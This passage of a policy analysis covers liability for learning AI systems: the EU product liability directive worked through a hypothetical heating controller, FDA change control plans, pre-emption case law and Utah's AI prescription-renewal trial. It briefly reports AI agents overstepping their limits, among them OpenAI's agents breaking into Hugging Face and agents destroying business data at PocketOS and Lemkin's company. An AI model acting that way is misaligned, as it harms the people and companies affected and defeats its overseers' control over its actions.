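If L is $50,000 and p is 20%, a well-funded A-corp expects to lose $10,000. An A-corp with only $1,000 can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose $200, and a shortcut that earns it $500 is worth taking. Owners could exploit this by giving risky work to A-corps with almost no money. The California Senate committee quotes a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that legal personhood for AI could let those who profit from it avoid liability.

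Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That rule would apply to an operator as inattentive as MJ Rathbun's, but it again relies on human negligence, so it would not apply to a careful owner whose A-corp had too little money to pay for the harm. Lawmakers could require each A-corp to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do, but someone would then have to estimate that damage for an agent that can rewrite its own instructions.

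## The European Union's product liability law for products that keep learning

California's AB 316 leaves the usual burden of proof on victims, but a new European law eases it for some victims. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, and requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn after sale. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The EU's 27 member states must pass national laws to match it. The numbered recitals in its preamble, published in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

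### Software, learning and control

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and AI developers as manufacturers. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. A chatbot's harmful advice could count as part of the product or as information. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between the design of Character.AI's app and the ideas in its conversations. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any business, which would protect unpaid volunteers who wrote part of OpenClaw.

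A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 lists nine circumstances for courts to consider, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale (Article 7(2)(c)). Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The more defensible reading of this is that unpredictability does not excuse an unsafe result. Read literally, it would make the manufacturer pay for every injury that follows from something the product learned, but Article 7 makes learning only one factor, and the claimant must still show that the product was unsafe. If a robot vacuum cleaner learns a new route and someone trips over the cleaner, it may still be as safe as anyone could expect.

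Under the European Union's product liability law, a product is not defective just because a better version comes out later. Without this rule, a company that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor has done, would create evidence with each release that the previous version was defective.

Under the 1985 law, courts judged a product's safety as of the day it went on the market. Under the new law, they also consider the moment when it left the manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) says manufacturers have control if they supply or approve components, updates or modifications, or if they are able to supply updates. An internet-connected heating controller can therefore remain in its manufacturer's control for years, even if the manufacturer never updates it.

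The manufacturer's control matters most for a defence kept from the 1985 directive. Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from any of four things within the manufacturer's control: software, a digital service that the product needs in order to work, a missing safety update, or a substantial modification. Recital 50 makes clear that machine-learning algorithms are included.

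A manufacturer could try to end its control over a product by giving up the ability to send updates, since the directive itself does not oblige anyone to provide them. It would still be liable for defects that already existed, such as a learning algorithm with no safe limits. The position is less clear for a product that learns entirely offline, because recital 19 bases continuing control on the ability to send updates, but recital 50 treats software as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it.

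### A heating controller that learns a dangerous routine

Suppose that in March 2027 a family in Germany buys a controller that learns when to run their home's electric heaters. Its maker can update it over the internet. In October 2028 the controller learns to run one heater at full power for hours every night, when electricity is cheap. In January 2029 the heater overheats and starts a fire, which injures the father and burns part of the house. The table compares the family's claim under the two directives, leaving aside any extra help from national law.

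| Question | 1985 law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Is the controller a product? | Yes, as a physical object, but software on the maker's servers is doubtful | Yes, wherever the software runs |
| Who must prove damage, defect and causation? | The family | The family, with the help listed below |
| Can the family get the maker's records? | The directive gives no right to them | Yes, once the claim is plausible |
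| When does a court presume a defect? | Never | If the maker withholds evidence, the controller breaks a relevant safety rule, or it obviously malfunctions |
| What if proof is too difficult? | The family loses | The court presumes what the family shows to be likely |
| Can the maker argue that the defect arose in 2028? | Yes, and it wins if it proves that this is probable | No, because it controlled the software |

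Under the 1985 law, the maker would produce logs showing that the routine began 19 months after the sale. The family could respond with Villasenor's argument that a controller able to learn such a routine was badly designed from the start. This might succeed, but an expert would have to examine software that only the maker holds.

Under the new law, the family first presents evidence that makes the claim plausible, such as a fire report that points to the heater and meter readings that show it ran at full power each night. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. Recital 42 extends this to documents the maker has to compile, such as a readable history of the controller's settings. National laws may differ on whether courts can order such documents. Denmark's draft law expressly allows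 these orders, while Finland's limits them to how existing evidence is presented (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

The maker can disclose only what it has. If the controller kept the routine in its own memory and burned with the house, there may be no copy. Missing logs lead to a presumption of defect only if a law required the product to keep them, and the directive does not require this. The family would then turn to Article 10(4), which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They must argue, but need not prove, that it is too difficult. They do not have to explain how the AI works, but they must show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely.

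Suppose an expert estimates a 65% chance that the controller caused the fire and a 35% chance that old wiring did. A court that normally requires near certainty would reject the claim, but under Article 10(4) it could presume the causal link. The maker could still rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the fire began inside a wall. The directive does not define "likely", so courts will have to decide how low a probability can qualify. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which might make the presumption easier to obtain there.

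The family might not need Article 10(4) if a court finds an obvious malfunction, such as the European Union's example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A heater that catches fire looks similar, but the controller's maker could blame the heater, which another company made. This argument is limited because courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of products used together, and a controller for heaters ought to be safe with ordinary heaters. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if that kind of defect typically causes fires.

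### If the owner blocks updates

Now suppose the maker discovered the routine in November 2028 and released an update that limited how long a heater could run, but the father had blocked updates after an earlier one deleted his settings. Recital 51 relieves a manufacturer of responsibility for a missing update if the owner failed to install it. The controller's maker still wouldn't have a complete defence, because the fault lay in the learning software it had supplied, and the update would only have corrected it. But a court could reduce or refuse the father's compensation if blocking the update was negligent.

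The result would be different if the only fault were a missing update. If criminals found a new way to break into the controller in 2028 and the father refused the security patch, the maker could argue that the defect arose after the sale and that fixing it was beyond its control.

A neighbour injured in the same fire would receive full compensation, even if the father was partly to blame. Under Article 13, only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce what the manufacturer owes. The manufacturer would have to seek a contribution from the father under national law. In the Key Largo case, the jury held Tesla liable for only a third of the compensation. Under the European rule, Tesla would have owed the victims the whole amount and had to recover the driver's share from him.

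### If another firm retrains the controller

Suppose a firm buys used controllers in 2028, retrains them to heat greenhouses and resells them. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. If a retrained controller starts a fire, the firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not changed. That would be easy enough if the defect was in a switch, but hard if it was in the model and retraining had adjusted all the model's weights.

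The original maker could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. This argument would fail if the maker had approved the retraining. Under recital 18, however, the maker does not count as consenting merely because it made outside connections technically possible or failed to forbid them.

A firm whose retraining falls short of a substantial modification would be a distributor, which is normally liable under the directive only if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month. The original maker could still argue that the firm introduced the defect. A buyer might therefore have no claim under the directive against either company, and would have to prove that the firm had been negligent.

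### When learning creates a new product

Safety laws for particular products may set their own tests for a substantial modification. Where they do not, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification, even if nobody sends an update. The product then counts as newly made available, or put into service, on the day the change happens.

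A substantial modification restarts the ten-year limit on claims. For a controller sold in March 2027, the limit normally expires in March 2037. If the routine it learned in October 2028 was a substantial modification, the new limit expires in October 2038. A fire in 2029 would fall within either limit, but a family whose house burned down in January 2038 could claim only under the later one. They would also have to sue within three years of learning about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

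A controller that changes slightly every night might pass the test for modification over a year, even though no single night's change would. There may then be no particular day on which it counts as modified. As with Cursor's frequent releases, a court would need records of how the system behaved at different times.

The definition also has the odd effect of making the length of a maker's liability depend on what it foresaw in its risk assessment. A maker that foresees that the controller may learn to run heaters all night keeps the original ten-year limit if this happens. A maker that never considered the possibility may face a new ten-year period. This rewards foresight, much as regulators do when they approve changes to medical devices in advance, but it could also encourage makers to list every imaginable change. Courts could reasonably decide that a vague warning that "the system may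 adapt" does not count as foreseeing a change.

The directive's wording leaves it unclear whether a controller sold before December 2026 can come under the new law because of what it later learns. Recital 39 describes a substantially modified product as new when it returns to the market, and recital 40 would date the controller's return from the moment it learned the routine. A family could therefore argue that a controller sold in November 2026 became a new product in October 2028. But the start date depends on when a product was "placed on the market" or "put into service", which the directive defines as its first supply or first use. And although Article 17 expressly restarts the time limit after a substantial modification, no article provides that such a modification also moves a product from the old law to the new.

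A controller that merely learned in the family's home would therefore probably stay under the 1985 law. The argument for applying the new rules is stronger if a firm retrained the controller and sold it again, because that is a second sale. It may be strongest for an online service whose supplier has replaced the whole model, because the new model is software, which now counts as a product in its own right. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may eventually have to decide. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects court rulings on the new rules to take some time, because the rules cover only newly marketed products.

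According to Reed Smith, the new law originally covered products placed on the market after December 9, while the 1985 law continues to apply only to those placed on the market before that date. Neither law would have covered a product launched on December 9 itself, so a correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day.

### Losses outside the law

Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses, but an insurer that has compensated the family can take over their claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. Neither a contract nor national law can cap the compensation, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms cap liability.

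The rules treat property and data differently. The father could recover the value of a laptop he used for both work and leisure, but not the value of a file he used for both. He could claim the cost of paying someone to recover family photographs, but not if he had a free backup. He could not claim for a printer he used only for work, or for the controller itself, because it is the defective product.

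The directive also excludes discrimination, breaches of privacy, and financial loss that does not result from covered damage. Many of the victims in the earlier cases would therefore get nothing from this law. PocketOS and Lemkin's company lost business data, Heyneman lost only money in Davos, and Shambaugh suffered harm to his reputation. The directive would also not cover a case where thieves read customers' records through a faulty login page, because recital 20 distinguishes leaked data from destroyed data.

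### Defects that science could not find

Manufacturers can also use what is often called the development risk defence. The maker of the controller would not be liable if it proved that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts look at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own ignorance is irrelevant.

The new law makes this defence harder to use for products that stay connected. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, which could suggest that the manufacturer may choose whichever suits it. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, so the more natural reading is that the defect must have remained undiscoverable throughout that period. A dangerous routine that no test could have revealed in March 2027 might have been obvious from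 the records of thousands of homes by December 2028.

The maker would also have to show that the defect was undiscoverable, not just that nobody predicted this fire. If the defect is the lack of a limit on how long heaters run, an engineer could have found it before the sale. The defence is more likely to succeed when no known method could have detected a harmful tendency in a model's weights. It then favours the makers of systems that nobody understands, which is hard to reconcile with recital 32.

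Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Some make exceptions, as Germany does for genetically engineered products. Finland has long disallowed the defence entirely, and its draft keeps that rule. The German family could therefore lose on this point while a Finnish family with the same controller won. Countries may keep existing rules like Finland's, but new ones must be limited to particular types of product and serve a public interest.

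### Which countries are ready

Progress on the national laws has been slow. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five, including Spain and Portugal, with no known public progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an October statement from the governing coalition. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirmed on December 1 that the German rules would cover apps and AI systems from December 9. At least four countries are therefore ready, and others may have finished during the autumn, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were also close.

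If a country misses the deadline, its old law stays in force. People generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company, so a Spanish family would have to ask the court to interpret the old law in line with the new directive, as far as the old law's wording allowed. If that failed, they might be able to sue the Spanish state for losses caused by the delay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

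The European Commission originally wanted a companion law for claims based on fault, such as negligence. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts presume causation under certain conditions and order AI providers to produce evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. A revised version in July 2024 put more responsibility on companies that deploy AI, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

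In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Kroet (2025) reported that Axel Voss, the German conservative leading the European Parliament's work on it, called this a "strategic mistake". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation in Paris, and suggests that American opposition may have played a part. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

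Suppose the family with the heating controller rents its home, and the landlord ignored two warnings that the heater was running all night. Because the landlord did not make the controller, the family would have to prove negligence without the new law's presumptions or the right it gives to see the landlord's records. The same is true of claims against a hospital or employer that uses AI carelessly. The withdrawn proposal would have helped with proof in such cases. It would have helped the rental companies in the PocketOS case less if national law did not let them claim for purely financial losses.

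Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Member states could have implemented it differently, but without it they keep their separate rules on negligence. A better argument for withdrawing it is that the new product liability law already covers most serious injuries. Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* makes this argument and considers ordinary civil liability sufficient for the rest.

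The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission blamed resistance from national governments. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview shortly before the debate that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer would have to pay. Her comparison works well for the heating controller, but the new law already covers that case.

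*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Van Sparrentak also wants liability for harm during testing and development. The lack of such liability is a more serious gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Product liability covers products that someone has placed on the market or put into service, and it is doubtful that a model still in testing qualifies. Hugging Face could not claim under product liability law anyway, because it is a company.

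### Is strict liability right for learning products?

Recital 2 of the directive justifies liability without fault as the only way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. The maker designs the learning system, sees data from many homes and can spread the cost of accidents through its prices, whereas one family can do none of these. Liability without fault should also lead makers to take precautions that a court might never hear about.

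How well this works depends on how many victims can prove their claims. Let c be the cost of adding a safety limit to each controller, R the reduction in the chance of a fire, L the average damage, and q the share of victims who win compensation. The limit saves the maker money if

q × R × L > c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit costs €3 and reduces the chance of a fire over the controller's life from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000, and that a fire does €150,000 of damage. The limit then prevents €6 of expected damage (R × L), a net gain to society of €3, but it saves the maker money only if more than half of victims win their claims. If only 30% win, the limit reduces the maker's expected liability by €1.80, so the maker has no financial reason to add it. If disclosure and the presumptions raise that share to 70%, the reduction is €4.20, which is more than the limit costs. The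 rules on evidence may therefore improve safety as much as the change to the definition of a defect.

Critics worry about the cost to European companies. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, argues that the AI Act already provides enough rules and that Europe's developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Their concern is hard to assess without knowing how much AI companies will pay in claims. By December 2030, the Commission must report on the directive, including its costs and whether manufacturers can get insurance.

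Strict liability could also discourage learning that makes people safer. Suppose that in every 100,000 homes with ordinary controllers, ten fires a year start because people leave heaters on, and the maker is not liable for them. A learning controller prevents eight of these fires but causes three new ones through bad routines. There are half as many fires, but the maker is liable for three instead of none, which costs it €4.50 per home. It might sell only the simpler controller. It could instead charge €4.50 more for the learning one, and customers should be willing to pay, because the controller prevents €12 of expected damage per home from their own mistakes. But this works only if customers believe the safety figures, and for a controller that keeps learning, last year's figures may be out of date.

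## Medical devices with changes approved in advance

Medical regulators can keep safety figures up to date by making a company retest its device before changing it. But if every new version needs a full review, improvements reach patients slowly. In the United States, a company can therefore ask the regulator to approve certain future changes along with the device itself. The company lists these changes, and the tests each must pass, in a document called a change control plan.

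The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed predetermined change control plans for AI in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022. A change that follows an approved plan needs no new application. The FDA's current advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan include a list of modifications, a test protocol and an impact assessment. The December 2024 version recommends the same three parts and explains them in detail.

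### What a plan contains

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model later to reduce false alarms. The list of modifications should describe this change specifically and state how often updates will happen, whether people or software will release them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA wants the list to be short and every item on it to be testable.

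The protocol explains where new data will come from, how the company will keep test patients out of the training data, what counts as a pass, and how the company will inform users and monitor the device after release. In the example, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the software detects, must stay within a set margin of the original version's. The company should commit to withholding any version that fails. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and all the changes together, since changes that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

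A significant change that is missing from the list, or that does not follow the protocol, is likely to need a new application. The FDA's examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
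| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients on whom there was little earlier data | The same retraining, but checked against a different standard of correct answers |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs |

The maker of the intensive-care alarm found that a retrained model could predict instability, which the maker had not set out to do. This shows how hard it is to list in advance everything that retraining may produce.

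The FDA will consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that makers set limits on these updates. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give a device unlimited permission to learn on its own. Departing from a plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have the device seized or seek a court order against the company.

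### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Doctors find this disease hard to distinguish from more than 200 others, and an unclear scan may lead to a surgical biopsy, which is dangerous. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company produced a second version under its plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA.

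The company kept the original model and trained a second one to work alongside it. The second model uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a full breath. The company trained it on the same group of patients as the original, with more information about each. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses the original model alone.

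Version 2 had to meet the same thresholds as version 1, with sensitivity above 30% and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, above 80%. IMVARIA also had to show that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It tested both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. These gains are small enough to be due to chance, but version 2 passed, so the company did not need a new application.

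The 30% threshold is stricter than it looks. To show at the usual 5% level that its true sensitivity exceeds 30%, a version must detect about 33 of the 83 patients with the disease, or 40%. Version 2 could have detected at most one patient fewer than version 1 and still passed. Version 2 still missed more than half of the patients with the disease, and 26 of the 63 patients it flagged did not have it. This accuracy may be acceptable for a tool that doctors use alongside other evidence, but not for one they rely on alone.

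Reusing the same patients made the comparison quick and fair, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. A company that tries many versions on the same patients may also find one that passes by luck, though there is no sign that IMVARIA did this. By the 3/n rule, even a clean result on 300 patients could not rule out a new fault that affects fewer than one in 100.

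Comparing each new version with the original prevents one kind of drift. If each version only had to come within two points of the previous one, ten updates could reduce sensitivity by 20 points without any of them failing. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each version with both the original and its immediate predecessor. Cursor published no such safeguard for its frequent releases of Composer.

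### Why so few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan. According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), 72% of the plans reported all four elements that the researchers checked: the three parts and a scheme for notifying users. The researchers used FDA databases, so some of the missing elements may exist in confidential documents, which a hospital deciding whether to accept updates can't see either.

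About a quarter of the plans did not report how users would learn of a change. Of those that did, 70% would update the labelling or instructions, and only 33% would show a notice in the software. A radiologist who uses a program every day is unlikely to reread its instructions.

Dabek and colleagues attribute the low uptake to "unidentified barriers". Timing is probably one, since the FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, late in the second of the three years. Another is that companies must predict their own improvements, and changing the plan usually requires a new application. Suppose a plan costs $200,000 to prepare and saves $100,000 for each application it avoids. The company saves money overall only if the plan avoids more than two applications. If half of the company's significant changes turn out to fall outside the plan, it has to make more than four to come out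 ahead.

Most companies avoid the problem by selling locked systems, which stay as they were tested but can still become less accurate. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that about 1,450 AI devices have been authorised since 1995, and Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe marketed devices as generally locked. Fibresolve is also locked between versions. Companies that sell worldwide have a further reason to lock their models, because *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Chinese and Japanese regulators also tend to approve locked versions.

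### Declines that nobody reports

When a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, its maker must report the event to the FDA. Afdideh and colleagues explain that makers do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy, because it is not an event. They cite Babic and colleagues, who reviewed 943 reports on 823 AI devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety.

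A scan reader might miss 10% of tumours when new and 15% three years later. A hospital with 200 tumour patients a year would then see 30 misses instead of 20. Any one of them could have happened when the device was new, so no single report would reveal the decline. The hospital could detect it by counting misses, because chance alone would rarely raise the number from 20 to 30. But a clinic with 20 tumour patients a year would see three misses instead of two, which looks like bad luck. Somebody has to combine the results from many clinics, and the maker is usually best placed to do it.

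This also costs the clinics money. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* that developers and hospitals often share the work of monitoring, so the American approach may work best in well-resourced places. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee how AI devices perform after release.

AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues propose, would make such checks routine. It retrains a model as new data arrive and then approves the new version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. Separately, it can raise an alarm about the version already in use. It can therefore detect when the new version is unsafe and the old one is failing too, which a simple pass or fail would miss.

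The researchers tested AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They ran 11 rounds and deliberately disturbed the data in several later rounds. In one round, sensitivity fell from the original 72.3% to 70.2%. This was still above the 66% minimum, but AEGIS flagged the new version for clinical review because the fall exceeded 1.5 points. In the last round, corrupted data reduced sensitivity to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the old one. But it also approved a version that wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, more than double the original 6.7%, because its minimum specificity was only 60%. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative. A hospital would need a stricter limit, because nurses may start to ignore alarms if the number of false ones doubles.

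A fairer test used real data from two hospitals. AEGIS had to detect when patients came from a new hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. However, its drift score detects only changes in the inputs. If a new strain of infection meant that the same blood results indicated greater danger, the inputs could look normal while the predictions became wrong. To detect that, a hospital must still compare predictions with patients' outcomes.

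### Planned changes and feedback loops in Europe

The EU's AI Act contains a shorter version of the American idea. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the legal requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A company could try to submit a single sentence saying that the model will improve with use, which the FDA would be unlikely to accept.

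Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Planned retraining can make this risk worse. Suppose a scan reader misses ten of 100 tumours, and doctors who see its results catch five of those. The other five patients are recorded as healthy. If the developer retrains on these records, the model learns to classify such tumours as healthy tissue. Testing on the same records hides the problem. They show only 95 tumours, of which the software found 90, so its sensitivity appears to be about 95% instead of 90%. The developer can avoid this by using biopsies or later scans to establish the correct answers. The FDA asks companies to explain in the protocol how they will determine these answers, which covers part of the same risk.

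Neither article will bind makers of medical devices before August 2028, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) note in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The EU's separate law on medical devices may require a new assessment after an update, and companies often sell models that never change because of the cost. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law, and the European Parliament was still considering the proposal in August 2026.

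Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but object that they cover only changes a company can anticipate, not open-ended learning. This is true, but a regulator can hardly judge the safety of a change nobody has described. A plan could still allow some open-ended learning by limiting results instead of methods, for example by requiring every new version to pass a fixed test before it is used on patients. However, the test might not cover a new kind of error.

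### Whether an injured patient can sue

In America, FDA approval can prevent a patient from suing a device's maker. A 1976 law forbids states to impose medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court treats duties under state negligence and product liability law as state safety requirements.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the full safety review for the highest-risk devices, and the Court barred his claims. *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker part that the FDA had only cleared, meaning it had found the part substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court let Lora Lohr's claims proceed because the FDA had reviewed the part for equivalence, not safety. It noted that the FDA spent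 an average of 1,200 hours on a full approval and 20 on a clearance.

Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, so most injured patients can still sue. Fibresolve instead took the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Neither case concerned that route.

No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to a change made under an approved plan. The likely results are:

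| Cause of the harm | Device with full approval | Device with ordinary clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The version the FDA reviewed | Most claims barred | Most claims allowed |
| An update that followed the plan | Undecided; probably barred if the claim attacks the plan's tests | Undecided; probably allowed |
| An update that departed from the plan | Probably allowed if state law imposes a matching duty | Probably allowed |

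An implanted defibrillator is a high-risk device that gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. In a hypothetical case, the original version detects 98% of these rhythms, and the plan allows any update that detects at least 95%. The maker releases a version that detects 96% and gives fewer unnecessary shocks, and a patient dies of a rhythm that the original would have detected. The family argues that releasing the update was negligent.

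The maker would reply that the FDA approved the 95% threshold, and that a jury demanding 98% would be adding to a federal requirement. The family could answer that the FDA approved a procedure and never saw this version or its results. They could also point out that a plan permits updates without requiring them, so the maker could have kept the original. The maker seems to have the better argument on the threshold, because the FDA has to find reasonable assurance of safety for every change in the plan, and the 1976 law bars additional state requirements even when a company could obey both the state and federal ones. The family's argument is stronger on matters the plan left open, such as which of two passing versions to release. A company with a vague plan would therefore have more freedom to change its device but less protection from lawsuits.

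If the maker had skipped a required test, the family could argue that state law already required the same care as the plan. *Riegel* did not bar such parallel claims. The family would need the test records. They would be better off than someone harmed by code from an unrecorded version of Composer, because federal rules require device makers to keep records for the expected life of the device, with a minimum of two years.

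There is also a practical reason to interpret the bar narrowly. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) argues that lawsuits reveal information regulators need about new risks. This is especially valuable for AI devices, because adverse-event reports miss gradual declines in performance. The opposing argument is that a company that has paid for a full review and passed every agreed test should be able to rely on the result.

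European product liability law has no equivalent bar. A maker can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, but a change control plan permits changes without requiring them. In America, a patient who cannot sue the maker may still be able to sue the doctor or hospital for using the device carelessly, so the bar could shift claims towards deployers.

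## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals with malpractice cover

Fibresolve advises a doctor, who makes the decision. A patient can sue that doctor if the decision was careless. Utah is testing a system that is eventually supposed to work without a doctor making the decision. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, start using AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors check every renewal at first and only a sample later. Malpractice insurance normally covers a clinician's professional mistakes, but Doctronic says it has a policy that covers the AI itself.

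### What Utah allowed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company while it tests a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence or for breaking certain telehealth rules. It also won't discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, so a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who never dealt with the patient.

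The agreement does not limit an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic must protect the state agencies involved from any claims. Utah cannot waive federal law, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The AI may renew 192 listed drugs, ranging from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system then checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and new illnesses. It either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4.

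Under the agreement, a doctor reviews the decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's founders described a stricter first phase to Fortune (2026), with 250 reviews in each category of medication, followed by random sampling of 10%.

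The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The list has nine categories, so the founders' version would mean 2,250 reviews. Only five of the 192 drugs are in the category for preventing blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, about seven of 250 patients would take one of those five. Seven reviews without an error could not rule out an error rate of 35%.

### If the model changes between phases

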